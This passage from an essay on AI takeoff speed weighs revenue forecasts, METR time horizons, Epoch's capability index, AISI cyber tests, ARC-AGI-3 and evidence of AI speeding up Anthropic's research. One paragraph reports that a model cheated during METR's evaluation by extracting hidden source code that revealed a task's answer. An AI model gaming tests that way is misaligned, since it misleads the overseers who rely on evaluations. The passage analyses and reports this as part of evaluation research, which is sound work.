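| Evenly from $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Evenly from $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% from $100 billion to $10 trillion, the rest evenly from $10 million to $100 billion | 1.05 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
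| Evenly from $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row concentrates the probability within a factor of ten of $1 trillion. Someone who had held that view all along would have learned almost nothing from the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic so far. But the next tenfold rise would double the factor by which the evidence counts against them, and they would have little room left to raise the ceiling. Someone who adopted the fourth row only after revenue had reached $100 billion would be fitting their prediction to a result they already knew.

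### Weak and strong thinking

Only a theory of what weaker AI can't do could justify concentrating the probability so high. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes one in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and without it has no truly transformative abilities. This is a reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't give a dollar figure for one.

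In the exchange with Christiano, another commenter attributed a similar theory to Yudkowsky, in which thinking comes in a "weak" and a "strong" kind and only the strong kind grows into generality. People who hold this theory look for the strong kind in a language model's output. If they don't find it, high revenue might surprise them about business but not about AI. Christiano found the distinction vague and wanted a description of the tasks that language models could not do. He also thought that people who believed in such a divide had generally been surprised by what the models achieved and should by now seriously doubt it. He expected that someone shameless enough could keep denying that AI was really thinking right up to the end.

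Byrnes gave a partial answer. He thought AGI had to be able to invent useful concepts that no person has thought of, notice and resolve contradictions in its beliefs, and retain and build on what it has learned. In his view, language models could do a little of this but would soon go wrong if they kept repeating the process. He thought a system that could keep going might become radically superhuman within a couple of years, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. He expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, though he said he could be totally wrong. He also accepted that anyone who, like him, had not expected language models to do so much had to revise their views.

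He kept to this position in *Foom & Doom* (2025), arguing that AGI would come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI that could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with little further research. He has since argued that developers cannot turn a model that learned by imitation into one that learns continually. His example of something today's AI can't do is founding a company and running it for years without human help, growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue. This is much easier to check than a distinction between weak and strong thinking. By this standard, Anthropic's sales don't impress him, because customers are paying for AI that people still direct.

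### How far a factor of three should move anyone

Christiano was frustrated that proponents of fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, did not acknowledge this evidence. He thought the combination of revenue, investment and the automation of real mental work was more than four times as likely if scaling leads to transformative AI as if it does not. He considered such signs almost certain in the first case and gave them at most about a 25% chance in the second. He had raised his own probability that scaling would lead to transformation soon from 25% to 50%.

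The commenter who had defended Yudkowsky replied that a confident person can keep their main view even after an update by a factor of four. Someone who was 95% sure of fast takeoff would still be 83% sure afterwards, and might not sound any different. Christiano answered that ten factors of two are enough to go from 99.9% to 50%, so nobody should ignore a couple of them every few years. Both calculations are correct. Yudkowsky has published neither a starting probability nor a ceiling, so it is impossible to say how much he should have changed his view.

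### Revenue can also grow too fast

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on world output until just before it transforms the economy, because it starts from such a small share. In a comment there, Christiano used a simple model in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output without making people more productive. In the year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much, total output rises from two to four times human output, the first doubling in a single year. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth makes it slightly more than a doubling. Tripling is therefore about as fast as AI output can grow in this model if a four-year doubling is to finish before the first one-year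 doubling starts.

If his guess of $1 billion for 2023 was right, revenue has since grown about 4.7-fold a year. In the same model, growth at that pace would produce the first one-year doubling of world output once AI output was about 37% of human output, or roughly $40 trillion a year. The economy would have grown by only about half in the four years before that. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's revenue test but a fast one under his world-output test.

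Christiano had become less sure of slow takeoff by the world-output test. He gave fast takeoff a 40–50% chance, up from 30% when he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, though nearly all of that was for cases close to the boundary, and he put the more sudden scenarios below 10%. He thought takeoff was most likely to be slowed by people and AI producing more together than they would separately. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks alone would make takeoff clearly slow, since people would still have to do part of the work. Another commenter thought this effect was small enough to ignore. The biggest question for Christiano was still how much AI would earn before it became transformative. He thought slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but if it stopped at tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend on how much investors' bets on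 AGI were worth.

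## 2024 to 2026: how fast and how smooth measured progress has been

Revenue depends on prices and how quickly customers adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do, but researchers have also measured ability directly. On the two broadest measures, progress sped up sharply during 2024 and has stayed fairly close to the steeper trend since. Scores on some narrower tests rose much more abruptly in 2026. There is also evidence, most of it from one company, that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

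### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what advanced AI models can do. Its researchers timed skilled people on programming and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how they turn the results into a time horizon, by fitting a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

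*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)*

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do every job that takes a person an hour, and the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

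In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

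The faster figure is less certain than it looks. METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them, so it estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate of the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the end of 2025, ranged from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings. The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of an early GPT-4 by 35%, which made the line between them steeper. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

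### The slope changed in 2024

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the acceleration. The index combines many benchmarks into one score because, according to Epoch AI, the best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks within one to three years. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together.

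Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy test and model B gets 90%. B's odds of success are nine times A's. On a harder test B gets 10% and model C gets 90%, so C's odds are 81 times B's. If the two tests separate models equally well, C's odds on the easy test would be 729 times A's, for a score of 99.9%. C's score on the easy test would be almost the same as any other strong model's, but C's lead is clear when B's scores are used to link the two tests.

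According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. The index's data from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less certain than the later one.

Both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that since then the index has risen 14 points a year at the frontier, but only 6 for models that don't reason this way.

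This is good evidence that reasoning models sustained the faster rate, but they can't have started it alone if the break came in April, five months before o1-preview. The exact month may not be reliable, because a few models on either side of the break determine where the two lines meet.

Epoch AI reports that three of four measures accelerated after 2023: the index, METR's horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. Epoch also tested how well several kinds of curve predicted data it had held back. One was a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity at a finite date, as might happen if AI's gains fed strongly on themselves. Across the three measures that accelerated, two separate straight lines predicted best. Up to that point, the record looked more like the arrival of a better training method than the start of an intelligence explosion.

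*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's update, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computation. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the computing budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it and raise total spending by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase multiplies total spending by 5.5.

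Growth in Epoch's index had not slowed by September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release thirteen months later, scored 167. At 14 points a year, the trend would have reached 165 by then, so Astra was about two months ahead of it.

### No clear jump in time horizons

The formula AI Impacts used for other technologies can be applied to METR's horizons by counting in doublings and assuming one every 89 days.

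| Step | Time between releases | Doublings | Progress at the trend rate | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) to o3 (121) | 51 days | 1.0 | 90 days | 39 days ahead |
| o3 (121) to GPT-5 (214) | 113 days | 0.8 | 73 days | 40 days behind |
| GPT-5 (214) to Claude Opus 4.5 (320) | 109 days | 0.6 | 52 days | 57 days behind |

All of these models were within two months of the trend. The next large step was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that this was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. On the trend, a doubling takes about three months, so Opus 4.6 was about a month ahead.

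These figures show no jump with Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, although it attracted far more talk of one. METR gave it a horizon of at least 16 hours. An increase from 12 hours to 16 is 0.4 of a doubling, which would take under two months even at a slower rate of one doubling every four months. The two models came about two months apart.

But METR's interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The low end would put it about two months of progress behind Opus 4.6, and the high end would put it nearly nine months ahead. Two months had passed since Opus 4.6, so the high end would mean a jump of almost seven months. METR had too few hard tasks to tell which end was closer to the truth, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with that task set. The measured horizon therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview was a jump.

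Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index gave a larger estimate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* interprets the result as a jump of more than six months, but cautions that the lead might be temporary if Mythos Preview used more computing power than the trend would suggest. Leaks suggested that the model belonged to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus series. The post adds that Anthropic might tune its models more closely to the tests in its own index than to those Epoch uses.

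Six months is well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it would still matter, because someone planning safety tests for autumn would have had to run them that spring instead.

### Hacking and unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence against smooth progress comes from narrower tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that models can finish by themselves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that in November 2025 it estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

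Cyber ability changed slope again in 2026 by AI Impacts' rule of thumb, which counts two surprising results in a row as a change in slope. The two models came from competing companies, so a quirk of Anthropic's training can't explain both results. But AISI said it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

AISI also tests models in simulated company networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. As with the twenty-step jobs described earlier, a modest gain in reliability at each step can take a model from never finishing to often finishing.

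The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, recorded an even steeper rise on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules players must work out for themselves. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

The test was new, so there is no earlier trend from which to calculate a jump. Plain percentages also compress differences near zero. Converted to odds, the scores rise from about 1 in 200 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September, or roughly threefold a month in both periods, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because three points can't establish a trend and the scale was chosen after the result was known. Yudkowsky complained about the same kind of after-the-fact choice in the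 arguments over Go.

The way the foundation chose the test made a steep rise more likely. Designers of a new benchmark look for tasks that existing models fail, so scores start near zero, and the test attracts attention only if models later improve. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that AI's ability at an unfamiliar kind of task can go from negligible to substantial in under six months, but AI in general may not have improved that abruptly. Epoch's index stayed close to its trend over the same months.

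Scores also depend on the software around a model. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% on the same games with a different set-up, which included features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage what it kept in memory. The rise from March's 0.5% to 99.9% therefore comes partly from the change in software, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison.

### How measurement hides and creates jumps

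A combined index can hide a jump in one skill. If one of four equally weighted skills made two years' progress overnight while the rest stayed on trend, the index would move ahead by only six months. Epoch's index works differently but has the same weakness. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares worried mainly about a few skills, such as AI research, that might outweigh all the others.

The units are also partly a product of the method. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on such a scale shows regular progress in getting high scores, but not that usefulness or danger grows by equal amounts. The scale can also change. Epoch AI announced in November 2026 that it was moving the index to a new statistical model (*Our latest work*).

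Tests that have become too easy hide large gains by the most capable models, as METR's did with Mythos Preview. Cheating can also distort results in either direction. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so a change in how often a model cheats could look like a change in its ability.

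Gradual progress can look sudden when it is tracked by release date, because developers save many versions of a model during training and outsiders usually see only a few. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) notes that an earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower and a later version solved it. Anyone who recorded one result per model name would have missed the improvement or dated it wrongly.

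Including unreleased models makes progress look faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He argues that the company's unreleased models contradict this reading because they show continuing acceleration. As with ChatGPT in 2022, people inside the lab saw more of the steps than the public did, but in 2026 they also saw faster progress.

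### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement requires AI to help more with AI research as it improves. Companies have published figures for how much of the research AI does, how much faster their staff work, and how much faster their models improve, but only the last measures progress itself.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. These are large changes in how the companies work, but even if AI does a quarter of a laboratory's work, the remaining human work could still limit how fast its research moves.

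Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to use Anthropic's code output to estimate the gain in speed. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was equally good and no wordier, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Even if he is right, the pace of progress might not double, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the pace grew with the square root of researchers' output and the square root of computing power, doubling their output alone would make progress only 41% faster.

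Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains in informal polls, saying its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR regarded this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had objected to the sample size of an earlier staff survey and to the wording and coarseness of its questions.

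The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people and examined confidential data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This would be a second acceleration, on top of the one in 2024.

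METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

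METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. METR also acknowledged that it might be underestimating the speed-up if automating more of the research leads to further gains. It saw no serious shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would halt progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its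 mind about this several times during the visit.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would give others a road map for going faster. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, and its conclusion went further than Anthropic's public risk report in August, which said research speed had less than doubled. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

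METR also reviewed whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

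### One push or a loop

A doubling of speed doesn't by itself show that AI progress is speeding up AI research. If AI tools raUsed a laboratory's progress from 10 points a year to 20 and it stayed there, the slope would change once, much as it did in 2024. In a feedback loop strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, each further 20 points might double the rate again, so the first 20 would take a year, the next 20 six months and the 20 after that three months. The two cases look identical until the end of the first year, and METR had only about that much data.

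Published estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in its report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 from METR. But METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models, and each estimate is an average over months. One would expect this rise from a loop, but also from a single acceleration as more data on it come in.

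Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. The tasks AI still does badly may matter more than how much code it writes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new results from METR's tests of public models on much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

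Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If choosing directions stays difficult for AI, the need for people to do it will limit how fast AI can improve AI. If AI gets better at it the way it got better at programming, that limit will disappear. We can't tell from the late-2026 test results which will happen.

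### The forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives figures for this loop. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast by the end of that year and three times as fast in January 2027. AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

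Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts the real world several months ahead of this schedule. But METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models improve from all causes, including more computing power, while *AI 2027* gives only AI's effect on algorithmic progress. The two can be compared by assuming that computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and that computing power's contribution has not changed. If total progress is now twice as fast, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If AI caused all of that increase, Anthropic reached the scenario's level for January 2027 in October 2026.

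If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it sped up algorithmic progress 2.1 times, roughly matching the schedule in *AI 2027*. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 times for total progress, the algorithmic speed-up is only 1.4 times, about the level the scenario had for early 2026. So the scenario might be three months too slow or more than half a year too fast, but it still did better than forecasts that expected no noticeable speed-up by now.

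In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the *AI 2027* scenario is badly wrong about real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on what their staff get AI to do, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks there than METR's trend suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

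Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research, because an assistant that handles many short tasks can save a lot of time without finishing a long one. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, and four months is a short period for measuring growth.

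### Which findings rest on one measure

Progress accelerated in 2024 on Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and Epoch's collection of mathematics tests, and later on AISI's cyber tests. All of these measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can check. They are strong evidence that AI improved faster at such tasks, including the competition mathematics on which Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet, but weaker evidence about judgement. AI revenue, which doesn't depend on such tests, has also grown quickly.

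Epoch's index and METR's horizons also both show that no model up to early 2026 was more than a few months ahead of the trend. The evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump of six months or more comes from Anthropic's index. A jump that large is within METR's interval, and AISI's results make it more plausible for hacking. The rise from almost nothing to 62.7% was on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3.

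The acceleration since October 2025 is clear only at Anthropic, and the claim about how much AI contributed to it depends on METR's interpretation of evidence that isn't public. If the rest of the industry is now speeding up in the same way, Epoch's figures should soon reflect that. On the scale Epoch used in September 2026, another year of growth at 14 points per year would raise the best score from 167 to about 181, while twice that rate would raise it to 195.

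## 2025: a concession on gradualness and two claims to have been right on speed

Even the steepest trends of 2024 to 2026 are far slower than the leap Yudkowsky described in 2008, and in 2025 he admitted part of the error. A user on X had written that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he also defended his record, writing that this was one of the few questions on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. He added that the gap was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

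In December he also claimed that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI much too late and had let this mistake guide its grants. People who had worked there or received its money disputed parts of this claim.

### Seven per cent of 75 years

Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Yudkowsky gave no dates for either figure. Counting back 75 years from 2025 gives 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think, and counting back five and a quarter gives 2020, the year of GPT-3. But GPT-3 is a poor match for Yudkowsky's remark that AI reached village-idiot level in 2024. The table shows how much the starting point matters if the end point is July 2025, when AI first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

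| Model that reaches village-idiot level | Months to July 2025 | Share of 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | 61 | 6.8% |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 32 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 14 | 1.6% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 10 | 1.1% |

The end point is harder to defend. The Olympiad is a competition for school pupils, and *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that about 8% of contestants win gold. Winning gold does not require Einstein's ability, so the 7% can only cover the part of the range from village idiot to Einstein that AI had crossed by 2025. If AI reached village-idiot level in mid-2024 and matches Einstein in mid-2030, crossing the whole range will have taken six years, or about 7.5% of AI's history by then.

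Five and a quarter years is about 270 weeks, and more than twice the two years that Yudkowsky treated in 2008 as the slow end of his range. But his forecast of "weeks or hours" was for an AI that was already improving itself, which GPT-3 could not do. The slow crossing is therefore stronger evidence against what many readers took from the chart than against his forecast of FOOM, which remains untested.

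The percentage supports him in one respect. If the crossing took 7% of the time, everything before it took about thirteen times as long, so the village idiot and Einstein would stand close together on a chart scaled in years. But years are a poor measure of how hard the crossing was. If worldwide effort on AI had grown by a steady 20% a year since 1950, the last five and a quarter years would account for about 60% of the total, so the human range could be most of the distance covered so far when measured by effort.

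### What the chart was supposed to show

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked at MIRI, welcomed the post but thought it came late. He considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and those around him being "super wrong" about how AI would go. He wrote that this had become increasingly clear over eight years and that, as far as he knew, they had never publicly reckoned with it. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had made the mistake, what it implied for the rest of Yudkowsky's views, and how long Yudkowsky now expected AI to take to move between levels.

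Adam Scholl objected that the chart had made no claim about time. He took its point to be that familiar differences in intelligence, such as those between people, tell us little about how much intelligence is possible. Nothing since 2008 has contradicted this. Shlegeris conceded that Scholl was right about the original essay and admitted to having been sloppy. He had read it as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next.

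Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He was admitting a mistake about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and hadn't been thinking of the room above Einstein. This settles what he conceded in 2025, but he may have meant something different in 2008. The word "apparently" leaves open whether today's models have anything like a person's intelligence or only produce similar work. Another commenter asked him why he thought "village idiot" was a sensible description of them.

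The participants also remembered the old forecasts differently. One argued that the crossing would look almost vertical even with ten more years and another slump in AI research. Others replied that newcomers didn't realise how fast a takeoff people used to have in mind. Scott Alexander, for example, had once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. A participant who had worked at MIRI recalled understanding Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. This participant thought many other predictions people at MIRI made at the time only made sense on that assumption. If so, the error affects more than one chart, because plans that assume no useful AI before AI can overpower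 humanity don't allow for years of experiments on chatbots.

Scholl doubted that the debate about takeoff speed had been settled, since neither of the doublings in Christiano's test had begun. Someone suggested that takeoff was already under way. One reply was that, if so, it was closer to what Christiano would call fast, because AI had not yet transformed the world by 2025.

### Did imitation slow AI down?

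Thane Ruthenis, who also wrote *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argued that the slow crossing reveals more about language models than about intelligence. A model first learns by imitating human writing. The internet supplies an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so a model goes from no ability to roughly ordinary human ability within months of training. The internet doesn't supply a similar amount of work by geniuses, so past that point developers have to find or create better data, or use reinforcement learning, which Ruthenis considers less efficient and less general. Each improvement then needs new research.

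On this account, the two people on the chart may still be close together. Ruthenis thought Yudkowsky had made a fairly minor mistake in failing to foresee the peculiarities of AI that learns by imitation. Ruthenis doubted that language models were on the path to AGI, but still expected any AI that was on that path to cross the human range about as quickly as the chart suggested.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the measurements show no such slowdown. If imitation had made progress fast only up to human level, progress should have slowed once developers could gain less from training on more text. METR's time horizons had kept growing at a steady or slightly faster rate. Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong comparison. A single training run takes a model from nothing to roughly human level in months, while going further takes years of human research. In the FOOM scenario, the same run would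 continue to superintelligence without people having to invent the next step. Greenblatt still saw no break, because performance had kept rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power.

As another commenter noticed, they were partly measuring different things. Greenblatt compared each model with the one before, while Ruthenis compared the start of one training run with its end, so both can be right. But "crawl" poorly describes progress after 2024, when the slope steepened just as developers began to rely less on imitation. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic also weakens the contrast, since people are no longer making every improvement unaided.

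A commenter suggested a related explanation, that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve standard problems. On this account, the crossing took years because adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would. As evidence, the commenter noted that people need far fewer examples than models do to learn something. Another commenter added that a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

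The comparison with game programs is weaker than it sounds. Developers have had little reason to make these programs learn from few games, because a program can easily play itself millions of times. Larger networks also learn more from the same data, and the game programs' networks are perhaps a hundredth the size of a language model, which is perhaps a tenth to a hundredth the size of a brain. The same critic doubted that intelligence is a single thing separable from knowledge. Human infants differ from young chimpanzees mainly in how readily they copy others, and people who become brilliant in one field often have foolish opinions about another.

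If ability is this uneven, the crossing has no single date. A language model may know more than Einstein did and still fail at tasks that almost any adult can manage. One participant proposed a more practical test, whether AI can, without help, replace the least capable people in a profession. The participant thought the answer might already be yes for therapy and tutoring but was probably no for many jobs that involve long projects. By that test, AI had not clearly reached the village idiot's level by 2025, and the chart had not yet been proved wrong.

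Another defender of the chart read it as a claim about design. The best and the mediocre models of 2025 have much the same architecture and training, with small refinements, just as Yudkowsky thought Einstein's brain differed only slightly from anyone else's. The defender therefore predicted that the computing power, energy and time that developers spent on the best models of 2025 would be enough to train a superintelligence, if they knew how, without superhuman AI helping with the engineering. Someone who extrapolates from scaling would expect a superintelligence to need much more. This version of the chart is more useful than the original because a developer could one day show it to be right.

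### The Olympiad bet

The Olympiad bet grew out of the 2021 argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. The best young mathematicians from each country compete at the Olympiad to solve six problems, worth seven points each. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that AI would win gold by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano first gave 4%, then estimated how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done at ten recent Olympiads. He thought it would probably have missed gold in four of those years, might have won it with some difficulty in four others, and had a real chance in two. He raised his figure to 8% because he had underestimated how often four correct solutions are enough for gold.

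Christiano set out the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the Olympiad had to win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. The terms came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to AI developers, which also required them to release the program's code before the contest began. Yudkowsky considered the code requirement a foolish obstacle, and Christiano didn't care about it. After they exchanged emails, Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

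Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined this as problem 6, unless that was a geometry problem, or an algebra problem in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. Yudkowsky didn't offer a figure. Neither would get credit for a bronze or silver medal, which Christiano thought considerably more likely than gold, so DeepMind's silver-medal-standard result in July 2024 didn't count for either of them.

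OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad on Saturday 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Both solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win*, DeepMind's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the four-and-a-half-hour limit. DeepMind's earlier system had needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score, according to TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. In a thread that Willison quoted, OpenAI described its model as an experimental research model and said it would not release anything so good at mathematics for several months.

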